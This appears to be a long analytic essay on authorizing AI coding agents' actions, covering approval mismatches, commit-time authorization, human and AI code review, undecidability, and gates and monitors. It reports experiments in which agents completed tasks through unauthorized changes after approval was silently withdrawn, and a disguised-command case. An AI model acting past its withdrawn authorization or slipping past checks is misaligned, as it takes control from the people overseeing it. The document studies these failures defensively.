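*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines how actions can differ from what was approved in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. It uses 17 security advisories, which are notices of flaws that the vendors have since fixed. Santos-Grueiro included only advisories that involved a lasting effect outside the scope of an approval or standing policy, and excluded cases where an attacker forged the approval or there was none.

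In 12 of the 17, the approval had never covered what the product did, and nothing had changed between the approval and the run. For example, a user approved a command without seeing some of its arguments because the display left them out, or a user approved a command in one folder and the product later allowed it in another. In one of the Claude Code cases, the user had approved a plug-in at a specific revision, but Claude Code installed the latest version from a branch with the same name as that revision. The fix was to check that the installed revision's hash matched the approved one.

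In the other five, the approval remained in effect after something it depended on had changed. In one, a user approved running a script file, and someone rewrote the file before it ran. In another, the owner tightened the policy while an approved action was waiting in a queue, and the action still went ahead.

The 17 cases don't show how common such failures are, and 13 of them come from OpenClaw. Santos-Grueiro also classified them himself. Still, the 12 are evidence that later tampering isn't the only way the approved text and the executed text can differ. If the screen omits part of a command, they differ from the start.

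Most of the fixes add a check for one particular fact. Santos-Grueiro proposes a general requirement instead, which he calls commit-time authorization. At the last moment when the system could still withhold an effect, there must be at least one complete and current justification for exactly that effect. A complete justification has up to five parts:

- a permission that nobody has withdrawn and that names the whole effect
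- the facts that the permission relied on, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that had to finish first
- a match between the permitted action and the requested one, including its target and content
- a route to the action that is still open, so that, for example, nobody has cancelled that branch of the work

All the parts have to belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket whose version number goes up with every change.

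| Approval | Ticket version it was given for | Still in force? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No, the approver withdrew it |

The ticket is now at version 8, and an agent tries to change it. A system that checks each condition separately finds that approval 3 is in force and approval 4 is for version 8, so it allows the change. The system should have required one approval that passes every check, and no approval is both in force and for version 8. Neither approval would permit a change to a different ticket, even if both were current.

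This mistake appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, but he also ran tests in which approvals changed while agents were working. The agents' instructions said they could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In 36 runs per model where the agent wasn't told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task through an unauthorized change in 25 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When the agents were told, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. When they weren't told but could look up whether their approval still held, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and completed the task without authorization in 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked in only 12 and completed the task without authorization in 22.

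In a second test, agents had to fix bugs and publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn approval to publish. A service that checked only whether the code was the expected version accepted all 12 publications by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A service that also checked the approval at the moment of publication accepted none. In 11 of the 12 runs with the second service, the agent instead published to a test site for which it had separate approval. In the remaining run, it stopped.

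The stricter check took less than a millisecond longer on average than a simpler authorization check, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds. Refused work is the greater drawback. When 16 workers held approvals for the same version of the same item, the first write changed the version and made the other 15 approvals useless.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer, that a service following the rule never allows an effect without a complete justification. The proof assumes that every protected effect passes through the check, and that the check and the change happen as one indivisible step. To rule out the ticket mistake, it also assumes that whoever issues approvals is honest and never reuses an identifier. The policy must also list every fact that matters, because the system cannot check a condition that nobody wrote down.

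The rule's effect in run B depends on that last assumption. If the three teams had required a separate approval for each bulk deletion, the database would have rejected the repair agent's command, because the developer's approval of the script didn't mention any deletion. But if their policy had accepted her permission rules as authority for any database command, the agent would have had a complete and current justification and would still have deleted the records.

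Binding her approval to the script alone would have made no difference. If Claude Code had stored the script's hash at the launch prompt and checked it before starting, the hashes would have matched in both run A and run B, even if she had said yes without reading a line. The check establishes the identity premise, that the script that runs is the one she approved, but it doesn't show whether she understood the script, whether its text determined what the repair agent would do, or whether her approval covered the agent's actions.

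## How much reviewers find when they read code

According to the comprehension premise, the developer knew everything about her script's behavior that its text determines. Researchers can test something close to this by planting a flaw in a program, asking programmers to review the code, and counting how many notice the flaw.

The number of flaws a reviewer finds is only a rough measure of how well she understands the code. She may read a line correctly without knowing that what it does is dangerous, or she may notice one flaw and misread everything around it. Still, a reviewer who overlooks a flaw usually doesn't know that the program can cause the resulting harm, and the premise requires her to know this.

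### Planted flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application for security vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven known vulnerabilities, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist, so some may have scored better only because they were more willing to report problems.

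Those developers knew what they were looking for. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people a code review without telling them the study was about security. Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

Each participant reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The code had one of two flaws, both caused by unchecked user input. In one version, the program pasted the user's input straight into a database command, so an attacker could type in extra commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other version, employees could buy extra vacation days, but the program never checked that the number was positive, so an employee who bought minus five days would receive money instead of paying it.

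Of the 80 people given the code with the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Of the 66 given the code with the negative-number flaw, 14 found it (21%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the remaining 28, 13 then found the SQL injection, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the negative-number flaw. Sixty of the 146 people never found the flaw in the code they were given.

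The line that sets the price of the vacation days is a single multiplication, and presumably every participant could have worked out its result for minus five, but most of them never thought of that input. So a reader can understand each line of a program and still not know what it will do with an input she hasn't imagined.

Some participants who succeeded only on the second try said they had been checking for good programming practice the first time. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested how much the reviewer's focus matters. They randomly assigned 150 participants to four groups, who all reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering new users. It had two flaws. If it failed to save a new account, it wrote the user's email address and password details to an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old hash function with well-known weaknesses.

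| Group | Found the leak into the log | Found the weak hash function |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No special instruction (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same request and a 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same request and a 7-item checklist written for this code (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues describe the effect of the request as an eightfold increase. That number is a ratio of odds, meaning finds divided by misses. Across both flaws, the group without instructions had 8 finds and 58 misses, and the other three groups had 127 finds and 107 misses. The odds were therefore more than eight times higher with instructions, but the share of flaws found was about four and a half times higher, at 54% compared with 12%.

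The checklists made no significant difference, even though they included items about the two flaws. More than half the people with the seven-item list missed the leak into the log. The only person who found the leak without instruction worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. Three people who missed the weak hash function said finding such flaws was not their job.

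Asking reviewers to look for something specific takes little effort and seems to help a lot. The launch card in Claude Code's desktop app has no instruction to look for possible damage. With a prompt to look for anything that could delete data or reach systems outside the project, users would probably notice more, though they might still miss half of these problems.

### What Chromium OS reviewers missed

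The people in these experiments were reviewing a stranger's code with nothing at stake, and might have been more careful with their own team's. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied real reviews from Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, where other developers must approve every change. They found 516 reviews where someone pointed out a security defect, and 374 where reviewers approved a change with such a defect that was found later.

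The two sets of defects were collected in different ways, so the totals don't show what share of all defects the reviewers caught. But some kinds of defect appear almost entirely in one set.

| Kind of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Poor coordination between tasks that run at the same time | 109 | 13 |
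| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Failure to restrict who can do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after the program has released it | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch defects they can recognize from a few lines. A dangerous function, for example, is easy to catch because its name appears in the code. Reviewers tend to miss defects that only show up when the code runs, or that require knowledge of a larger part of the program. They were also more likely to miss a defect when a change touched more folders. Reviewers with more reviewing experience missed more, possibly because they were reviewing harder changes.

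In run B, the developer could have recognized a plain instruction to delete a folder by reading a single line of the script. But deleting the customer records depended on facts outside the script, such as where the database password was. If she had been reviewing the whole project, those facts would have been the kind that Chromium OS reviewers often missed.

### Finding some defects and finding all of them

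*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, an Entropic Thoughts blog post about research on code review, cites an estimate that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of reviewing in a day, at a pace of less than 50 lines per ten minutes. Few other uses of a developer's time are as productive, and the team benefits from each defect found even if the reviewer misses others.

The comprehension premise asks for much more. It says that the developer knew everything the text settles, so a single oversight makes it false. Suppose that a program has seven defects and a reviewer has an even chance of finding each one. Suppose also that the chances are independent, meaning that finding one defect makes her neither more nor less likely to find another. On average, she finds three and a half. The chance that she finds all seven is

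(1/2)^7 = 1/128,

or about 0.8%. Even if she found each defect nine times out of ten, her chance of finding all seven would be only 48%.

More reviewers would help, but slowly. If two people each have an even chance of finding a given defect, there is a 75% chance that at least one of them finds it, and a 13% chance that they find all seven defects between them. It takes six people to raise that chance to about 90%.

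The independence assumption is not realistic, because how careful or tired a reviewer is affects her chance of finding each defect. In the most extreme case, she finds all seven defects half the time and none the other half, which still averages three and a half. So one reviewer's chance of finding all seven is probably higher than 0.8%. But colleagues who trained together and work on the same project tend to overlook the same defects, so six of them together find fewer than six independent reviewers would.

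The developer's ten-line script is close to a best case for the premise. She could read it several times in ten minutes, and she plausibly understood everything that can be known from the text. This would be much less plausible for a script of several hundred lines with thirty long prompts.

A reviewer who overlooks something may still have approved it, as with the skipped command, but that doesn't apply to the vacation program. Its code multiplies a number of days by a price, and no sensible reader would take approval of that line as permission to pay employees for buying a negative number of days.

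### When an agent wrote the code

Most of the evidence on how people review agent-written code comes from open-source projects. Many of these projects keep their code on GitHub, where a proposed change is called a pull request. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in fairly popular projects. They found no review for 61% of them. AI systems alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total.

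These numbers make human reviewers look more neglectful of agents' work than they were. The count would miss a reviewer who approved a change without commenting, and people reviewed human-written changes about as rarely. In projects with both kinds, a person took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones.

But 26% of human comments on the agent-written changes in those projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Such instructions may improve the code, but they are weak evidence that anyone understood it.

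Reviewers may also read less closely as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, the share they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The agents' changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period.

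A higher approval rate isn't necessarily a mistake, since reviewers may learn which tasks an agent does well. The drop in comments is more worrying, though reviewers who trust an agent for good reason would also comment less. We can't distinguish justified trust from careless review without knowing how many defects the reviewers missed. The same problem arises when an agent repeatedly asks for permission during a run.

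Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer to counting missed defects. They took 675 security-related changes written by agents and ran Semgrep, a tool that analyzes source code without running it, on the code before and after each change. Of these changes, 104 added at least one possible weakness.

Of the 675 changes, the projects merged 354 and rejected 219. Semgrep had flagged 51 of the merged changes (14%) and 29 of the rejected ones (13%), so the decision to merge or reject did almost nothing to keep flagged code out. For three of the five agents in the study, the most common weakness in merged changes was path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the permitted folder. Semgrep's warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and reviewers may have correctly judged some of them harmless. But Rabbi and colleagues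 found that projects often rejected changes for other reasons, such as missing tests or a lack of activity.

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, identified 1,293 security-related changes by agents. Projects took longer to review these than agents' other changes and merged a smaller share of them, so reviewers seem to have been more cautious. However, rejection was more closely linked to how complex and wordy a change was than to whether it explicitly dealt with security. This fits the experiments, in which people were better at reacting to what was on the page than at working out its consequences.

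None of this shows that agents write worse code than people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written directly into the code, in 2.9% of agents' changes and 4.6% of human ones. Differences between agents were larger. Within 90 days, projects had undone 6.1% of the merged changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those by another agent, Devin, and 11.5% of those by humans.

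The studies by Duma, Rabbi, Siddiq, Kraishan and their colleagues all used the same collection of pull requests, which Kraishan dates to between December 2024 and July 2025. Their results therefore don't independently confirm one another, and the agents they studied are more than a year old. Better agents would make merged code safer without improving reviewers' understanding of it.

### What reviewers say they trust

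*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, asking the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes. About 65% said they initially trust AI-written changes less, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of the review, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. With AI-written changes, they were also more likely to want to think through the critical cases themselves and less likely to accept passing tests as enough.

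These are reports of what people think they do, but if reviewers really worked this way, the comprehension premise would be more plausible for agents' code than for people's. Rahman and colleagues also summarize an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but more complex code made developers more likely to accept revisions that were wrong.

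A smaller experiment had a different result. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair generated code, and those who knew a language model had written it did more checking of some kinds and performed better in some respects. The difference may be because the students were repairing the code rather than deciding whether to accept it, since suspicion is probably more useful to people who are going to work through the code anyway.

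Reviewers also rely on whoever submitted the change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from a survey of 239 practitioners, reports that respondents were more willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with a reason, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. At Claude Code's launch prompt, the only person who could fill that role is the user, who can ask Claude to explain the script but has no colleague who already understands it.

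### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) concludes from problems like these that people should stop reviewing most code. He argues that human review made sense when one person wrote the code and another checked it independently. An agent can produce hundreds of lines that look right but contain subtle errors that are hard for a person to catch by reading. Careful checking takes more effort than most reviewers can give, so they approve code because it looks right and passes its tests. As agents write more, the review queue grows and each change gets less attention.

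He proposes that a second, independent agent review the code. People would review it only when that agent is unsure, the change is high-risk, the design is novel, or the code is regulated and a named person must be legally accountable for it. He thinks human review of any other code gives only the appearance of assurance.

"Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs", a 2015 paper by researchers at Microsoft, reports that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. Monperrus cites it for the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code, but it was published long before agents wrote any. *Habituation at the Gate* would have been better support.

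Entropic Thoughts replies that this describes reviewers' comments, not how many defects they find. Reviewers also comment on style, naming and design, so comments about defects can be a small share of the total even if reviewers find most defects. At four comments per review, more than half of reviews could include one about a defect. The post also cites an older estimate that review finds an additional 60% of defects for 15% more development time. These figures come from books published in 2003 and 2010, so they don't establish how well people review agents' code, but they are evidence that review finds some defects.

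In a 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers who had no instructions found 12% of the flaws, which is close to what Monperrus would predict. Those asked to look for security problems found more than half. Some of the failure he describes therefore comes from not telling reviewers what to look for, and a team can correct that without giving up human review.

Neither reply shows that people are better than agents at finding defects, and Monperrus has a strong case on that point. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that a person had eventually identified. The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, described the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time. A model from about five months earlier did so 47.7% of the time.

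Half of the 1,000 bugs were found only after the project had merged the change. The best AI reviewer caught 64.2% of these, which had got past any human review the projects did before merging. It did worse on large changes and on bugs that required knowledge of other parts of the program. On a company's private code, which more often requires such knowledge, AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5 percentage points. The AI reviewers also spent most of their time reading the code and rarely ran it. So they have similar weaknesses to the Chromium OS reviewers.

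Giving people AI-written reviews to work from may not combine the strengths of human and AI review. According to Yang and colleagues, a controlled study found that such reviews drew expert developers' attention to the issues the AI had raised. The developers saved no time, and they found more minor issues but no more of the severe ones, which matter most to someone deciding whether to let a script run.

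AI reviewers also raise many points that aren't worth acting on. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), which covers 3,109 agent-written changes, projects merged 45% of those that only AI had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed, though the difference may partly reflect which changes people chose to review. Among 98 changes that only AI had reviewed and that projects closed without merging, 60% had reviews in which less than about a third of the comments were useful.

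Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, especially if both models are from the same family. He suggests using several different models and requiring them to agree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes three small experiments that test this kind of setup on five short functions, each with one planted bug. When Claude reviewed code that Claude had written, it caught some bugs every time and missed others every time. With four models from three families, detection rates still ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model family.

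One function used the wrong method to calculate a rate between two known values. The code was tidy and its logic was sound, but the method violated an unstated convention. In all five runs, Claude objected to something else and declared the function correct. A different model can help when the author's model has overlooked something in the code. Neither a different model nor a human reviewer is as likely to help when the code doesn't contain the information that makes it wrong. For example, no human or AI could have learned from the developer's script that two other teams needed the customer records.

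Even if agents became much better reviewers than people, their reviews could not support the argument that the developer approved run B, because approval is a person's decision and the comprehension premise is about what that person understood. Monperrus counts refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) among the routine changes that an agent can sign off. The developer's script could easily look like refactoring. If her team adopted his proposal, the script might run without any person having read it. A person would have approved only the arrangement under which agents review scripts, not this particular script.

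## What source code settles before a program runs

According to the determination premise, the text of a script settles the effects of running it. The developer's script starts agents, which complicates matters, so it helps to try the premise first on ordinary programs that involve no language model. Here is one:

```javascript
let total = 0
for (let n = 1; n <= 10; n++) total = total + n
console.log(total)
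```

This program adds the numbers from 1 to 10 and displays 55. It uses no outside input, so it displays 55 on any working computer on any day. The premise is true of this program, and anyone who knows the language can work out everything it does from its source code.

Here is another:

```javascript
import fs from 'node:fs'
for (const name of fs.readdirSync('reports')) {
  if (name.endsWith('.tmp')) fs.unlinkSync('reports/' + name)
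}
```

This program deletes every file in the folder `reports` whose name ends in `.tmp`, an ending that usually marks temporary files. Each line is clear, but a reader can't tell from the code which files it will delete. If a colleague has saved her only draft there as `budget.tmp`, she will lose it. The effects also depend on where the user starts the program, because it looks for `reports` inside the current folder.

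The second program's source code settles only which effects follow from a given state of the machine. Most useful programs are like this, because people run them on files, messages or measurements that the programmer never saw.

The text, the input and the state of the machine together settle the effects of an ordinary program. A defender of the comprehension premise could appeal to this, but it makes the premise much more demanding, because the reviewer would have to know the input and the state as well as the text, including what will be in `reports` when the program runs.

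Approval doesn't always require this. Under the description rule, someone who approves the second program also approves deleting a hundred leftover files she has never heard of, because she approved a rule that plainly covers them. It is less clear whether she approved deleting `budget.tmp`. The same doubt arose when a blank version name led an agent to delete a whole folder.

### The halting problem

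Even when the text settles everything, a reader may be unable to find out what it settles. Alan Turing proved a version of this in 1936. In modern terms, no program can take any program and any input and always answer correctly, in a finite time, whether that program would eventually stop on that input. This is the halting problem, and it assumes that programs can use as much time and memory as they need. The proof is short:

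1. Suppose that there is such a program, `halts(p, x)`, which gives the right answer for every program `p` and input `x`.
2. Use it to write another program, `contrary(p)`. This runs `halts(p, p)` to find out whether `p` stops when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` predicts that it will stop, it loops forever. If `halts` predicts that it will loop forever, it stops. Either way `halts` is wrong, which contradicts step 1.

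Running the program and waiting can show that it stops, but can't show that it never will. If it is still running after a year, it might stop later or run forever.

A reviewer is more likely to ask whether a program ever deletes a file. Suppose that a company sells a checker that always answers this correctly. Anyone could then use it to find out whether a program P stops on an input x:

1. Write a new program, Q. It creates an empty file, simulates P on x, and deletes the empty file if the simulation ends. In the simulation, Q works through P's instructions without carrying out any deletions they contain.
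2. Q deletes a file if P stops on x. If P never stops, Q never deletes anything.
3. Give the text of Q to the checker. If the checker reports that Q deletes a file, P stops on x. If it reports that Q never does, P runs forever.

This would work for every P and x, so it would solve the halting problem. The company's checker therefore cannot exist. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same construction with a program that opens a safe.

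Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes the result. It concerns properties that depend only on the function a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `unlink`, which are often easy to check.

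Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't cover file deletion either, because two programs can give the same outputs even if only one of them deletes a file. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) doesn't address this limit when it applies the theorem to whether an agent uses only approved APIs, the interfaces through which programs use other software. Its conclusion is still correct for arbitrary programs, because Pérez-Acle proves a version of the theorem for any property that depends only on a program's observable behavior.

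His proof starts with a program that runs forever without doing anything visible. Suppose this program obeys the rule and a second program breaks it. A third program can silently simulate P on x and, if the simulation ends, behave like the second. This third program breaks the rule exactly if P stops on x, so a perfect checker for the rule would again solve the halting problem. If the first program breaks the rule instead, the same argument works with a second program that obeys it.

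### What the theorems leave open

These theorems rule out a single procedure that is right about every program, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. For example, it takes no special skill to prove that the program that displays 55 never deletes a file.

Other short programs are much harder to predict. One of Pérez-Acle's examples goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it reaches one that is not the sum of two primes. If the action is deleting a file, the program's text determines whether the file is ever deleted, because the program takes no input. The program will eventually delete the file unless Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, so a programmer could understand every line without knowing whether the program would ever delete the file.

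The text of the Goldbach program settles what the program does, but the reader doesn't know everything it settles. The determination premise therefore holds and the comprehension premise fails, so undecidability is a problem for comprehension. The determination premise fails for the `.tmp` program because the text doesn't settle the program's effects. The same problem arises for any program whose effects depend on input or on the state of the machine.

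The halting problem is solvable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite. A program without input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But there can be too many states to check in practice. A computer with only 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

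A time limit helps more. To find out whether a program without input deletes a file within an hour, we can run it for an hour on an isolated computer. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than running the program in every case. As in Turing's proof, a program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so if the checker finishes well before the hour is up, its prediction is wrong.

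Programs like that are rare unless someone sets out to write one. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% of them performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran each one for 8 steps missed 30.2% of those that did so, but a 32-step test missed only 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none at any length. Random instructions are a poor model of the code that people and agents write, so the percentages don't apply to it. Still, the results suggest that the halting problem matters little when reviewing ordinary code and more when reviewing code designed to fool the reviewer.

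### Analyzers that err on the safe side

Static analysis means drawing conclusions about a program from its source without running it. Suppose a static analyzer's job is to clear programs that never delete a file. It is *sound* if no program it clears ever deletes a file, and *complete* if it clears every program that never does. An analyzer could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by clearing everything, but neither would be useful. The argument about Q shows that no analyzer can be sound, complete and certain to finish.

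Designers who want soundness usually rely on over-approximation. The analyzer considers a set of behaviors that includes everything the program can do and often some things that it can't. Consider this program, in which `readLine()` returns what the user types:

```javascript
const n = Number(readLine())
if (n * n < 0) deleteFile('customers.db')
```

The program is harmless, because the square of a number the user types is never negative. But many analyzers save work by keeping only a rough record of each value. An analyzer that records `n * n` as a number, without its sign, must treat a negative result as possible. It therefore finds a possible deletion and rejects the program.

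An analyzer that tracked signs would clear this program, but it would reject other harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound analyzer fails to clear infinitely many programs that satisfy the rule. He also shows how to construct such a program, only slightly longer than the analyzer. The program runs the analyzer on its own text, deletes a file if the analyzer clears it, and otherwise does nothing. A sound analyzer can't clear this program, so the program never deletes anything.

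Linux can run small programs, called eBPF programs, inside its kernel, the core of the operating system. Before loading one, it runs a static analyzer called the verifier, which checks that the program uses memory safely and finishes on every input. Because the verifier over-approximates, it can reject safe programs, as *Keel* (2026) explains. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers made because the verifier had rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, developers split a large program into smaller ones to stay within the verifier's limits, and in 9 they worked around bugs in the verifier.

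One remedy is to attach to the program a proof of whatever the verifier can't establish by itself, so that the kernel only has to check the proof. According to *Keel*, two projects have used such proofs to get the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. But *Keel* also reports 13 previously unknown bugs in the kernel's proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through even if the method itself is sound.

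Restricting what a program can do also leaves less to analyze. Claude Code's workflow scripts, for example, cannot open files or run commands. The developer could therefore be sure, even without reading her script, that it would not delete anything itself, but she could not be as sure about the agents it started.

### Reading a program and watching it run

Dynamic analysis means drawing conclusions about a program by watching it run, and testing is the most familiar kind. Ernst (2003), in *Static and dynamic analysis*, describes how static and dynamic analysis complement each other. A sound static analysis covers every possible run but loses detail. For a function that returns the absolute value of a number, it might establish only that the result is not negative, or only that it is a number. Both statements are true for every input but may be too weak to be useful. A dynamic analysis can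 record exactly which values the program computed and how long it took, but only for the runs someone observed.

Ernst recommends using both static and dynamic analysis. A static analysis can show that some facts don't need to be recorded during a run, which reduces the overhead of the dynamic analysis. The same check can also be done either way. Two tools for finding memory errors, Purify and LCLint, follow almost identical rules, but Purify applies them while the program runs and LCLint applies them to the source.

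He also argues that the methods have more in common than people think, since both examine only some of the possible runs in detail. A tester chooses particular inputs, and a static analyzer might cover only runs that go through each loop at most once. The methods differ in how the runs are chosen and in what is assumed about the rest.

A test is most useful to a reviewer when it fails. If a program deletes a file in one run, that proves it can delete files, but a thousand runs without a deletion are weaker evidence that it can't, because the next run may be different.

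Testing every input in every possible environment is impractical, though in theory it would show everything a program can do. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, far too many to test. The files on the machine, the date and whatever other programs are doing add further possibilities. The `.tmp` program would pass every test on a computer where nobody gives important files that ending.

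A well-chosen sample of inputs can reveal a lot, but the people who choose it have the same blind spots as reviewers. Most reviewers of the vacation program never thought of an employee buying minus five days, and a tester who didn't think of it wouldn't have tested it either. Longer runs don't always help. Pérez-Acle tested the Goldbach program for up to a million steps, and the forbidden action never occurred. The result would have been the same whether the conjecture is true or first fails at some enormous number.

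Using static analysis and tests together leaves fewer programs in doubt, because analysis clears some harmless programs and tests catch some harmful ones. Some of the remaining programs are also harmless, but neither method can identify all the harmless ones.

### Code that arrives during the run

Both the reviewer and the static analyzer need to see the code. But a two-line program can download text from a server and execute it as code. Its source settles only that the computer will run whatever the server sends. The server could send harmless code on the day of the review and something else the next day. Approving such a program, like approving a saved workflow by name, means trusting whoever controls the content.

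A program can also build new code while it runs. In the disguised command case, the script unscrambled a hidden instruction just before passing it to an agent. The source code contained everything needed to unscramble the instruction, so it settled what the instruction would be. A patient reader could have unscrambled it herself, but not if the script had needed a key downloaded during the run.

Zeller's *Program Analysis* (2003) lists code loaded during a run among the obstacles to reasoning from source. He considers missing code the biggest obstacle, because if some of the code that runs is unavailable for analysis, "anything can happen". His example is `sprintf`, a standard function that turns values into text. Programmers often use it without having its source, so their conclusions depend on the assumption that it works as expected. The prediction that the first program displays 55 depends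 on the same assumption about `console.log`. That assumption is reasonable for a function that millions of programs use, but much less so for code from an unfamiliar server.

### Does undecidability make fixed permissions fail?

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) draw a bolder conclusion in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security of AI agents. They argue that the halting problem makes static permissions fail. Static permissions are a list of what an agent may do, set in advance and not adjusted to circumstances.

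Their Theorem 1 concerns the property that an agent will never, on any input, generate a sequence of actions that violates its permission set. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide for every agent whether it has this property. The proof has three steps:

1. Suppose that there is a perfect verifier, V, which always answers this question correctly.
2. For any program M and input w, construct an agent whose prompt tells it to ignore all outside instructions and simulate M on w. If and only if M halts, the agent is to carry out a forbidden action called `DELETE_ROOT`.
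3. If V calls the agent unsafe, M halts on w. If V calls it safe, M never halts. V would therefore solve the halting problem, so V cannot exist.

This is the same argument as the one about Q, with an agent in place of the program. It assumes that an agent can carry out any computation, however long, and that the agent in the argument follows its prompt perfectly. Real agents have limited time and make mistakes, but the theorem is correct under those assumptions.

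Static access control can block an action without anyone predicting whether an agent will request it, so Shi and colleagues are wrong to infer from their proof that such control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents. Suppose the agent in the proof runs behind a gate, software that every action has to pass through, and the gate refuses `DELETE_ROOT`. If M halts, the agent requests the action and the gate refuses it. If M never halts, the agent never requests it. The deletion doesn't happen in either case, and nobody has to find out whether M halts.

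The theorem is about whether an agent will ever attempt something forbidden. An enforced permission set can make such attempts fail for every agent, including those whose attempts no one could have predicted, as long as the gate works correctly and the agent cannot bypass it.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a rule against writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. No static analysis can decide for every program whether it would ever break this rule. A monitor that runs alongside the program can still enforce the rule by intervening when the program is about to write there. Other kinds of rule are harder to enforce, but the monitor can enforce a simple prohibition like this one without predicting the rest of the run.

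*The Two Boundaries* (2026) extends the undecidability argument to monitors, claiming that a monitor that has to handle any program cannot always tell whether one is about to break a policy. That is true while the program is still computing, since it may never reach another action. But once the program requests the action, the monitor can compare the request with the list. *Intent-Driven Computing* objects that monitors observe effects only after execution, when the damage may already be done. This is a good objection to monitors that only keep a log, but it does not apply to a gate that intercepts each action beforehand.

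Shi and colleagues also consider permissions that depend on the current context. They point out that an agent may run a harmless-looking command that lists the files in a folder, and later run one that erases the disk. To recognize the danger at the first command, a system would have to predict everything the agent does afterwards. But it could also allow the first command and refuse the second.

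Harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions is harder to prevent, though a gate that remembers earlier actions can prevent some of it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example of a cap on the total an assistant may transfer to one recipient in a day. The cap is fixed in advance, and the gate only has to keep a running total.

The examples in *SoK* are better evidence against static permissions than its theorem is. In December 2025, the Doubao AI Phone, which has a built-in agent, reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Users had asked the agent to grab tickets or limited offers, and it tapped so fast that the apps flagged it as a bot. The agent was allowed to simulate taps, which was all the phone's permission system checked.

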